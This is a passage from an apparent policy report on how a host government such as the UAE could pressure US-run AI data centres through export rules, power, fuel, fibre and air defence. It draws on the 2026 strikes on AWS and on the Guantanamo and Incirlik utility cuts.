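The US government briefly tried to regulate the security of these sites through export controls. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule covering advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* summarises it as a system of country tiers with security and reporting safeguards. According to Shah and Feldman, the rule restricted where companies could store model weights and required data centres to keep them on different servers from other companies' data.

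The rule would also have limited dependence on any one host. Large cloud companies that wanted a general approval could have placed no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any single country outside a group of close allies, which did not include the UAE. This cap might have reduced a host's leverage more than any requirement about guards, because a company that lost 7% of its capacity could probably move its most important work elsewhere.

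In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but in July 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The department still requires a licence for advanced chips going to certain destinations, including the UAE, and it can attach security conditions to each licence.

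In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that officials were still "engaging" with the two companies about the requirements. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called them a "vague mandate" and urged the government to publish them. Morgan Lewis mentions that earlier authorisations for UAE companies involved enhanced physical security, so at least some conditions concerned the buildings. It is not publicly known whether any of them covered who employs the guards,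 who controls the substation or who provides the fibre connection.

UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon, no longer need a licence to receive advanced chips in the UAE. The change was made by *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. To keep it, they have to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The rule doesn't define what becoming a U.S. company means. The expiry date gives Washington an early opportunity to add conditions for G42 and Core42, but the approvals for the American companies don't expire.

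The July rule sets no conditions on guards, utilities, fibre or where companies may store model weights. It does let the American companies import certain security equipment, such as thermal cameras, more easily. Chips that arrive without a licence carry no licence conditions, so any security terms would have to come from elsewhere, such as a private undertaking or an agreement between the two governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), mentions the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure, but not the security of the sites. The rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia.

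An unapproved Emirati company would need an American licence to take over Oracle's chips. Emirati government agencies already have approval to receive such chips, so on the face of the rule a ministry could take possession of them without breaching that requirement. The approval excludes state-owned corporations, which would need their own. Washington could respond to a seizure by revoking the approval, and other export restrictions on particular users and uses would still apply. But the licence requirement itself seems to give an American operator little protection against seizure by the state.

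### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its own controls for American chips the Regulated Technology Environment and says they are approved under Commerce Department guidelines. They include physical and digital access controls, personnel screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and segregation of regulated computing. G42 also plans to verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and to let the relevant authorities track this.

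These measures seem mainly intended to reassure Washington that Chinese users won't get the chips. G42 doesn't say who employs the guards or who may pass the inner door, and its description doesn't mention power or fibre. G42 refers to the "principles" of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The catalogue has entries on visitor access, power cabling and emergency power, but G42 doesn't say which ones it has adopted.

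A landlord's security system can keep strangers out and still give the operator little protection from the landlord. At a G42 site, an operator worried about the Emirati state would be relying on a company close to that state to report unauthorised visits. Continuously copying the access logs and camera footage to the operator in the United States would make a visit harder to hide, but would help less if G42's staff could disable the cameras or issue passes in false names.

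### Embassies and data embassies

Embassies have much stronger legal protection. Under Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent, even in a fire. They may not search the premises or seize property there, and the host has a special duty to protect the embassy from intruders. Article 25 obliges the host to provide "full facilities" for the mission's work. These arguably include electricity and water, though the convention names neither.

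A commercial data hall gets none of this protection, because the convention covers premises used for the purposes of a diplomatic mission, and selling computing power is not one of those purposes. The United States could put government servers inside its embassy in Abu Dhabi, but protecting an AI campus in the same way would require the UAE to accept a for-profit industrial site as part of the mission, which seems very unlikely.

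Estonia has obtained similar protection for a data centre in Luxembourg through a separate 2017 treaty, reproduced in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017). The site is usually called a data embassy, a place abroad where a state keeps its own data and systems. According to the explanatory memorandum, it is not legally an embassy, so its privileges come from the agreement itself. They cover the premises, equipment and data, but not the people who work there.

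Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's approval to enter, although the agreement presumes that approval in a fire or other dangerous emergency. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations makes a similar exception for consulates. Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own, and it may not seize the equipment, search the data or restrict the site's communications. If force majeure interrupts those communications, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission. The agreement defines force majeure as an event beyond the two governments' control, so a cut that Luxembourg ordered wouldn't qualify.

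Luxembourg's duty to keep the power on is less clear, because no article mentions electricity. Luxembourg has to provide the premises "in full working condition" for hosting Estonia's systems, and a server room without electricity hardly meets that description. But Luxembourg could argue that the phrase covers only the room's condition when Estonia received it. The memorandum leaves the parties' detailed obligations to a separate lease, which may settle the point.

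Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. This might be the most valuable term for an AI company, because building a new site in the United States takes about that long under the Carnegie model. An operator could therefore have a replacement ready before it had to leave. Estonia also keeps the right to recover its equipment and data after termination, and a company with billions of dollars of chips in the hall would want the same right.

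The arbitration clause is less useful in a crisis. Each government has two months to choose an arbitrator, and if the tribunal is still incomplete after three months, either can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. On the earlier estimate, an idle 1-gigawatt site would waste about $1.5 billion of capital value in 90 days, possibly before the arbitrators had met. The tribunal could eventually award compensation, but it couldn't supply the site with power in the meantime.

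Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Both guests are states protecting their own data, and Luxembourg wants a reputation as a safe place to keep it. A host that mostly wants AI services and investment from an American company has less reason to grant immunities, though it might grant them to win a project.

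Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025 that could cover companies as well as foreign governments. It proposes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use, with sovereign immunity, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA* (2025). An extended hub would let a foreign operator serve customers under the law of its home country. In a virtual hub, a service provider could choose foreign law to govern its customers' content. A hub could be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*.

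An American AI company would fit best in an extended hub. Pinsent Masons notes that this would require an agreement between the two governments, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws. The US government might be reluctant to do this for a private company. A virtual hub would be easier to set up, but a choice of law for customers' content does not protect against the host blocking access to the site or cutting its power. The proposal was still a draft when CMS published *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

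The United States could negotiate a treaty for commercial AI sites that went further than the Estonian one by explicitly requiring the host to keep power, water and fibre connected. A host that cut the supply would then be breaking a promise to the US government as well as to a company, which would do more harm to diplomatic relations. It might still decide to accept that harm, as Cuba did when it broke its agreement to supply water to the American base at Guantanamo Bay.

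## Outages at working data centres

A host may disconnect a data hall legally or in breach of contract. How quickly computing then stops depends on batteries, generators, fuel and spare capacity elsewhere. Outages at working data centres are the best evidence of this, although equipment faults, accidents and air strikes caused most of them.

### How power reaches a chip

Electricity reaches a large site over a high-voltage transmission line and passes through the substation to the switchgear. This set of large switches and circuit breakers distributes the current among the buildings and switches to another source if the grid fails. The current then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics take over within milliseconds if the power is interrupted. Power supplies in the racks and regulators next to each chip then lower the voltage to less than one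 volt.

Some of the power turns into heat at every step. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2% to 3% in the site's distribution equipment, 2% to 4% in the UPS, 4% to 6% in the rack supplies and 8% to 12% in the regulators. At these rates, 77% to 85% of the power on this path reaches the chips, which also turn it into heat. The cooling system has to remove nearly all of this heat.

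The line and the substation store no energy, so if either fails, the hall depends on its own reserves. The table gives typical figures, though designs vary.

| Stage | How long it carries the load | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid feed | Indefinitely | A fault, or the utility opening a breaker |
| Rack power supplies | Hundredths of a second | Their capacitors run down |
| UPS batteries | 5 to 15 minutes | The batteries run down |
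| Diesel generators | One to two days, longer with deliveries | Empty tanks, a breakdown or an order to stop |
| Coolant already in the pipes | Seconds to minutes | The coolant gets too hot |

Generators usually start within about 15 seconds and take over the load within a minute or so, which leaves the batteries some time to spare. Cooling has a smaller margin. Mughees and colleagues report that one of Nvidia's newest racks, the Vera Rubin NVL72, draws between 190 and 230 kilowatts. Suppose that a rack draws 200 kilowatts and that its share of the coolant is 100 litres of water. Each litre absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for every degree it warms, so if the chillers stop while the rack keeps running, the temperature rises by

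200 ÷ (100 × 4.2) ≈ 0.48 °C per second

or 20 degrees in about 42 seconds. The chips would then have to slow down or switch off. Storing 1,000 litres of cold water for each rack would extend this to seven minutes, which may be long enough to restart the chillers.

Switching to backup power works on a large scale. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres drawing about 1.5 gigawatts to switch to their own backup systems, according to Mughees and colleagues. A similar fault in July 2026 caused a switch of more than 3 gigawatts. Both times, the grid suddenly had too much generation. A utility could deliberately cause such a disturbance and claim it was a line fault, although the disturbance would also affect the neighbours. It would work better as a warning than as a punishment, because the operator would lose little computing time if the backup systems worked.

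Abruptly disconnecting a very large customer would also cause trouble for the host. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could use power equal to a quarter of current demand. Each gigawatt would therefore equal about a twentieth. If the utility disconnected a gigawatt of demand without warning, power stations would have to reduce their output within seconds to keep the grid stable. The utility could avoid this by lowering the supply in steps, but this would give the operator time to save its work.

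### What a sudden stop does to the work

Training a large model means adjusting its weights over weeks or months, with thousands of chips exchanging results at every step. If some chips lose power, the rest have to wait, and the run stops. The operator therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume. After a stop, the operator loses the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time needed to restart.

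On the earlier estimate, a 1-gigawatt site wastes about $16.4 million of capital value each day it sits idle, or roughly $11,400 a minute. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden stop would destroy an average of 15 minutes of work, worth about $170,000. This is small compared with the cost of staying idle, and a hall that loses power completely may need hours to restart its cooling, network, storage and servers in the right order. Some parts may not come back on.

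AI companies are used to interruptions. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 Nvidia chips and reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, nearly eight a day, most of them due to hardware faults. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A brief power cut would be one more interruption, though larger than usual because it would affect every machine at once.

A training checkpoint is of little use during a long blackout if the only copy is on disks in the hall that lost power. At 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second fibre connection can send that abroad in about 19 minutes, so an operator could keep a recent copy in another country and resume training if it had enough chips there.

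A data centre answering users' requests has less work to save in an outage, since users can resend interrupted requests. But Mughees and colleagues point out that operators generally can't delay these requests without users noticing, so the spare chips at other sites have to be ready when the outage begins.

### Diesel, gas and the gate

A diesel generator burns about 0.25 litres for each kilowatt-hour it produces. A site that draws 1 gigawatt uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, and running it on diesel therefore takes

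24,000,000 × 0.25 = 6,000,000 litres a day

or 200 tankers carrying 30,000 litres each. That is one tanker every seven minutes, day and night, and each one has to use the host's roads and pass the outer gate. The first 200-megawatt phase of Stargate UAE, which needs about 236 megawatts with cooling and losses, would still take around 47 tankers a day.

Storing more fuel on site delays the problem. A gigawatt site would need 12,000 cubic metres for two days, nearly five Olympic swimming pools. It would also need 400 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, plus spares. An operator might reasonably decide to back up only the cooling, the network, the storage and its most important services, and let the training chips stop.

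The operator decides which servers run, so it can make its generator fuel last longer by shutting some of them down. Fuel that lasts two days at full load could support a tenth of the load for about 20 days, if the cooling power falls in proportion. Some customers could then stay online while the operator negotiated or moved their data. A host that wanted to stop everything quickly would have to interfere with the generators.

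Gas turbines or gas engines on the campus can replace the grid feed, and companies in the United States increasingly use them because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. At 40% efficiency, a gigawatt of gas generation burns about 5.7 million cubic metres of gas a day. A site normally gets this through a pipeline and stores very little. In the UAE, state-controlled companies produce and deliver most of the gas, and part of the country's supply comes by pipeline from Qatar. The host could therefore still cut the site's power, by closing a pipeline valve instead of disconnecting a substation. Trucks could deliver liquefied gas instead, but at about 50 cubic metres a load the site would need nearly 200 loads a day, about as many as with diesel.

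A host can't stop sunlight at the gate, but collecting enough of it takes a lot of land. Masdar, an Abu Dhabi state-owned renewable energy company, and the power buyer EWEC are planning 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a steady gigawatt. An operator couldn't fit that inside an ordinary campus fence, and a plant outside the fence would need a power line across the host's territory.

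Several kinds of backup would still help, because the host would have to cut all of them to stop the site. A site with a grid feed, a gas pipeline and two days of diesel could keep running through any one failure. Blocking the grid, the gas and the diesel tankers at the same time would look deliberate, whereas the host might plausibly deny that a single cut was intentional.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

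The most relevant outage happened in the UAE itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides each region into availability zones, which CRN's *'Objects' Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* describes as groups of data centres with independent power and connectivity. The UAE region has three zones. MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company has three data centres in the UAE, one in Dubai and two in Abu Dhabi.

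At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March 2026, objects struck one of AWS's zones in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the fire, according to AWS status updates reproduced in The Times of India's *Amazon gives update on fire at two datacentres in UAE*. Five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power, and it expected to need several more hours after that to restore connectivity. Before dawn the next day, it still could not estimate when power would return.

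Firefighters have a good reason to stop the generators as well as the mains, because backup generators start automatically when the mains fail and could leave crews spraying water around live equipment. Nobody has suggested that the fire department wanted anything from Amazon. But the local authorities were able to switch off Amazon's backup supply, and the company could not restart it without their permission, even with fuel in the tanks.

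It is unclear how much time the wait for permission added to the outage. AWS did not say when permission came, and the strike had damaged the building so badly that the zone would probably have stayed offline for a long time whatever the fire department did. An official who wanted to misuse the same power would need a fire, or a plausible claim of one, and could then draw out the safety inspection.

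An operator can prepare for this by dividing a campus into blocks with separate electrical isolation, so that a fire in one gives no reason to shut down the others. It can also agree with the fire service beforehand on who inspects a damaged block and how soon. A host determined to cause trouble could ignore the agreement, but the operator would then know that something unusual was happening.

### From one zone to a region

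The second zone lost power on the morning of 2 March. AWS had designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone, and S3 had kept working normally after the first strike. But with two zones impaired, customers saw high failure rates when storing or retrieving data. They couldn't start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, although AWS said those already running in the third zone should not be affected.

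AWS at first neither confirmed nor denied a connection with Iran's attacks, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). About 36 hours after the first strike, AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed nearby and damaged a site in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires.

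More strikes followed. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes an internal AWS message from early April in which each of the two regions had one zone out of action and another "impaired but functioning". A strike that week had started a fire in Bahrain. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). At the end of that month, Amazon had suspended billing in the region and still expected repairs to take several months, according to *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (Arab News, 2026).

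Markovic reports that on 15 September AWS gave up trying to restore data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone hit by the first strike. The damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and exceeded what the company's redundancy design could withstand. AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been working normally in March. It planned to replace the damaged UAE infrastructure and promised customers there an update within months, but customers in Bahrain would not get an update until early 2027.

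Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had already moved, using backups or data they could still reach. Only customers with no copy elsewhere lost data permanently. An AI company could likewise lose customer records or a checkpoint that existed only in the damaged hall. A finished model would normally survive, because its owner keeps other copies.

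Physical damage takes far longer to reverse than a power cut. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average US construction cost of about $11.7 million per megawatt of data-centre capacity, which comes to $2.3 billion for 200 megawatts, and points to long construction times and scarce parts. A host seeking a concession would prefer a cut it can reverse, so the AWS case is poor evidence of how long a coercive blackout would last. It is still good evidence of how a cloud service behaves when more sites fail than its designers allowed for.

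### Cutting the fibre

A host can also cut a site's international connections while leaving its power on. The UAE's international traffic travels through a limited number of submarine cable landing stations, many of them around Fujairah and Dubai, and over land through neighbouring countries. Two state-linked carriers, e& and du, handle most of it. Buying a line from each therefore protects a site against a broken cable or a fault at one company, but does little against a government order for both to cut service.

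Many submarine cables run through the same narrow waters. Seventeen pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). In March 2026 fighting also threatened the Strait of Hormuz. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the network company Kentik, said he was not aware of both routes ever closing at once.

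In September 2025, several cables failed in the Red Sea near the Saudi port of Jeddah, probably because a ship had dragged its anchor across them. This partial loss slowed internet connections in the UAE, Pakistan and India. Microsoft warned users of its Azure cloud that traffic through the Middle East would be slower, but it rerouted the traffic and kept the service running. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a detour of 10,000 kilometres each way adds a tenth of a second to a round trip, which someone using a chatbot would hardly notice.

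A government order can cause a much wider outage than a ship's anchor, because it can reach every licensed carrier at once. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce routes to the addresses they can reach. On the night of 27 January 2011, the Egyptian government told the country's internet providers to disconnect, and within about an hour they had withdrawn around 3,500 routes. Most of the country stayed offline for five days. One small provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, remained connected for several days longer. Iran was more selective in November 2019, when it blocked most access to the foreign internet for about a week while many domestic services kept working.

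A host could isolate one data hall without cutting off the whole country's internet. Large cloud companies often lease their own channels on a fibre, and a carrier can switch off the equipment that lights them. It can also disable the tenant's connections in the meet-me room or block particular addresses. An official could present any of this as a fault or an enforcement action, though the operator would soon notice that its neighbours' lines still worked.

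The computers in an isolated hall may keep running. A training run whose data is already on site can continue until something needs attention. The hall may still serve local users if the login systems and other services it depends on are also in the country. During the AWS outage, customers lost much of their ability to manage machines in the region, but some machines kept running.

Losing all network contact disrupts some kinds of work less than losing power, but it is worse for security. Staff in the United States could no longer watch the machines or erase the keys, so the operator has to choose how long the keys should last without contact. With a limit of ten minutes, an ordinary network fault could stop the whole site, while a limit of a week would give the host that long with readable weights still in memory. Since complete loss of contact should be rare at a site with several network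 routes, a limit of a few hours seems a reasonable compromise.

A satellite terminal could carry an emergency command to erase a key, because the command needs very little data. But the host licenses satellite equipment and could jam the signal, so keys that expire automatically are safer.

### Protection from attack

The March strikes also showed how much a site depends on the host for defence. Fences, guards and cameras can stop people on foot, but not drones. Kahn notes that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines usually stand in the open, where an attacker can disable them without hitting the server halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline. Based on the cooling estimate above, this could happen within minutes.

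A data-centre company can buy thicker walls and spare chillers, but it can't lawfully fire missiles into the host's airspace or jam radio signals without permission. American forces could help. In January 2022, US troops at Al Dhafra Air Base fired Patriot interceptors at missiles that Houthi forces had launched towards Abu Dhabi. But the troops are in the country with the host's consent, and their commanders may give other sites priority over a company's servers.

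Iran's April 2026 video about Stargate UAE included a map that supposedly showed the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location near Al Dhafra was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter later confirmed it to Reuters. Reuters does not report an attack on the complex.

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September about the redesign of the 5-gigawatt project. Besides adding interceptors and spreading the later phases across the country, officials were considering putting some halls underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling were also likely. The first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the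 changes would affect the project's cost and schedule.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that the details were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards. This is consistent with the report, since a company can keep building the first phase while planners change later ones. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), also reported that work had continued, after the companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the war.

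Better protection from Iranian attack may make the operator more dependent on the host. Soldiers who run the interceptors might need to work inside the outer perimeter. Jamming equipment could block the operator's satellite link as well as an attacker's drone. A hall inside a mountain is hard to hit, but it may have only a few tunnels for people, power, fibre and cooling, and whoever controls those tunnels controls the site. These drawbacks are probably acceptable while missiles are the greater danger, but the operator should consider them when it assesses the new design.

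The host could also use defence as leverage, by hinting that it might move an interceptor battery to protect something else. The threat would be hard to prove, since no country has enough interceptors for every target and commanders have to choose which to protect. It would also be risky for the host, since an attack could destroy buildings and chips owned by its own companies.

### One host or several

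AWS's three zones in the UAE gave good protection against the failures they were built for, such as a fire or a local power fault, but much less against war. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. A hostile decision by the host government could have the same effect without damaging anything, because that government can give orders to the utilities and carriers that serve every zone.

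A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that each site has a 2% chance of a serious local failure in a given year, and that the host has a 1% chance of doing something that stops all the sites in its territory. For simplicity, count both sites as lost if each fails at some point in the year. With two sites under one host, the chance of losing both is

1% + 99% × (2%)² ≈ 1.04%

A third site under the same host lowers the chance of losing everything only to about 1.00%. If the operator instead puts its two sites under two unrelated hosts, each site has about a 2.98% chance of failing for one reason or the other, and the chance of losing both is

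(2.98%)² ≈ 0.09%

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the host is a larger risk than several simultaneous local failures. Dispersing the Abu Dhabi campus across the UAE would leave the 1% in the calculation unchanged. It could also add a weakness, because a training run spread over several locations needs very fast fibre between them, and a cut to one of those links could halt the run even if every hall still had power.

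Separate hosts also have to be far enough apart that one war does not damage sites in both, as happened to AWS in the UAE and Bahrain. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported that companies including the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were working again within days of the strikes, as affected services moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. The app of the Abu Dhabi bank ADCB was still down. EnterpriseAM had also moved its own website, and had to restore some missing data by hand from its local systems.

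An operator can move work from a failed site only if its other sites have room. With two equal sites, it has to keep half of its total capacity idle, or use it for work it can drop, so that either site can take over all of the essential work. With five equal sites, it needs to reserve only a fifth. This favours spreading the work over several hosts, but each new site that runs the company's best models also needs a copy of their weights. An operator worried about both blackouts and theft might keep those models in a few well-protected countries and use the other sites for older models whose theft would do less harm.

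## Historical cases: hosts that cut water or power to US bases

American military bases are the closest historical parallel to a US-run data hall abroad. American commanders control what their forces do on the base, but the water or electricity may come from a utility that the host controls. Cuba cut the water to the base at Guantanamo Bay in 1964, and Turkey cut the power to Incirlik Air Base in 2016. Neither cut disabled the base for long, though the reasons only partly apply to an AI site.

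### Guantanamo Bay, 1964

On 2 February 1964, the US Coast Guard seized four Cuban fishing boats less than two miles off Florida's Dry Tortugas islands. When an official told President Lyndon Johnson the next day, Johnson thought it didn't "amount to much one way or the other", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Florida then claimed the right to prosecute the crews. On 6 February Cuba shut off water to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and Fidel Castro announced that it would flow for only one hour a day until the United States released the fishermen, Time reported.

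The water came from a pumping station on the Yateras River, about four miles outside the base. *The 1964 Water Crisis*, a chapter of a history of the base, puts normal use at 2 million gallons a day, for which the United States paid about $14,000 a month. The base had about 14 million gallons in storage, enough for a week of normal use or four weeks at a quarter of normal use. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Johnson that the base was "in no trouble" militarily but the politics were "dynamite", according to a transcript in the Miller Center's *I Think It’s Dynamite*.

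The next day the White House (1964) accused Cuba of deliberately breaking a 1938 water supply agreement that Castro had personally supported in 1958. Castro was still a rebel leader then, and that November his forces were interfering with the same supply. The State Department prepared to send Marines to protect the aqueduct if the water stopped again, according to an *Editorial Note* in its published records. In 1964 the agreement gave Washington grounds for a complaint but no means of restoring the supply.

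The base limited household water to three one-hour periods a day, closed its swimming pools and stopped its laundries and water-cooled air conditioners. Ten days later, most of these services were running again, except the pools. Barges brought water from Jamaica, and two tankers eventually delivered 293 million gallons from Florida, about five months' normal use.

Rear Admiral John Bulkeley, the base commander, refused the hour of water a day that Castro had offered and had the flow shut off, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Dry Pipes, Liberated Water, and Struggles for Legitimacy*. When Castro accused the base of secretly taking Cuban water, Bulkeley invited reporters to watch workers cut the two supply pipes on 17 February, and the pipes were dry. The Press' *U.S. Cuban Base* (1964) reported Bulkeley as saying that he had no orders to do this but had told Washington he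 would go ahead "unless otherwise directed". He wanted to disprove the accusation, but cutting the pipes also made it harder for Cuba to bargain by offering to restore the water.

For a permanent supply, the Navy had a desalination plant at Point Loma, California, taken apart and shipped to the base. It produced its first fresh water there on 26 July, 171 days after the cut. Two more units brought capacity to 2.25 million gallons a day on 6 December, ten months after the cut. The project cost $10 million, not including the tankers, or about as much as 60 years of water from Cuba at the old price.

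Johnson also ordered the base to employ fewer Cubans. About 3,000 worked there, and their pay, some $6 million a year, was about 35 times the value of the water sales. McNamara wanted most of them dismissed for security reasons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), Attorney General Robert Kennedy objected that this would hurt loyal employees, and CIA director John McCone warned that other countries with American bases might fear the same treatment. Johnson sided with McNamara. The base dismissed more than 2,000 Cubans and hired 700 Jamaicans.

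Castro got the fishermen back. Time reported that a Florida court acquitted the crewmen and fined the four captains $500 each, and that they all sailed home in their boats. They would probably have gone home even without the water cut. The Miller Center's *We Don’t Want Your Damn Water* (2022) reproduces a call in which Johnson told a senator that most of his advisers thought the arrests had been a mistake. By cutting off the water, Cuba lost its water sales, most of the wages and any further use of the pipe as leverage.

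Cuba had also kept pumping water to the base through the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 and the missile crisis in 1962. Cutting the water then might have given Washington a reason to invade, whereas the risk was tolerable in a dispute over fishing boats. If this explanation is right, a host's restraint in a serious crisis is poor evidence of how it will behave in a minor one. An operator that watched only for major breakdowns in relations could miss the smaller dispute that led to a cut.

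### Incirlik, 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Incirlik, a Turkish-owned base, hosted American aircraft that were attacking the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Syria and Iraq. Turkish authorities cut the base's commercial power at about 7:30 the next morning and closed the airspace, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported. They also stopped people from entering or leaving the base, according to a US consulate message quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey authorities impose lockdown at İncirlik air base*. Flights resumed on 17 July, but commercial power stayed off until 22 July.

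American military sources disagree about how long the outage lasted, but six days is the better figure for the time without commercial power. The U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base* dates the outage from 16 to 22 July. A series of articles from the base carries a standard introduction about an "eight day" outage, yet one of them, Rumbaugh's *39th CS keeps comm channels open* (2016), reports that power returned after six. The longer figure may come from counting every calendar date from the coup attempt on 15 July to the 22nd. Sisk's *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) describes the power failing that first night while American aircraft were still out on missions, so some people at the base may have started counting then.

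Generators kept the base working. After two days of constant refuelling, staff began to worry about the fuel left in the storage tanks, according to Rumbaugh's *39th LRS fuels mission*. A C-5M transport aircraft then flew in about 5,500 gallons. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James later said there had not been enough reserve fuel to power the whole base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage*. The base left less important buildings without power, and some airmen slept at their workplaces because only those had air conditioning.

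The backup system also had gaps. Some of the relay stations that carried phone and computer traffic around the base had faulty generators, and one had none. Contractors were absent, and the Air Force brought in more than 50 people from other European bases to maintain generators, water treatment and other equipment (Sanders, 2016, *USAFE Airmen integrate, coordinate continuing 39th ABW missions*). A data hall could have similar problems if its main generators worked but a pump controller or network cabinet had no backup, or if the only technicians who understood the equipment worked for the landlord.

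### How much the cut affected operations

On 16 July, Pentagon press secretary Peter Cook announced that air operations at Incirlik had halted. Cook (2016), in *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*, also said that the loss of commercial power "has not affected base operations". Both statements can be true because the closed airspace stopped the flights. Once Turkey reopened it, flights resumed while the base was still running on generators.

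The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Christopher Garver, called the effect on the ground "exceedingly minimal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*. He credited aircraft from other bases, which needed extra aerial refuelling to reach their targets. According to a Military Times article reposted on RallyPoint, Incirlik flew slightly fewer missions against ISIS from 16 to 19 July. A-10 attack aircraft, normally based there, flew fewer hours, while F-16s, F-15Es and B-52s flew more. The campaign was barely affected, but Incirlik lost a day of flying and some missions after that. Similarly, a cloud company that redirected its customers to other countries could report little disruption while one of its halls stood idle.

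The Pentagon did not expect the base to operate indefinitely without outside power. Cook said that power "could become a limiting factor" over time (Baldor, 2016, *Base in Turkey used for US-led missions still without power*). Officials were also doing "prudent planning" in case they had to move operations elsewhere (Power Magazine, *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base*). The base withstood a six-day cut, but this does not show that it could have withstood a month.

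### Pressure on Washington or internal security

Erdogan blamed the coup attempt on Fethullah Gulen, a Turkish cleric living in Pennsylvania, and wanted the United States to extradite him. Erdogan's labour minister accused Washington of being behind the coup. The power stayed off for five days after flights resumed, and the Pentagon couldn't explain why, so it was reasonable to suspect that Turkey was applying pressure.

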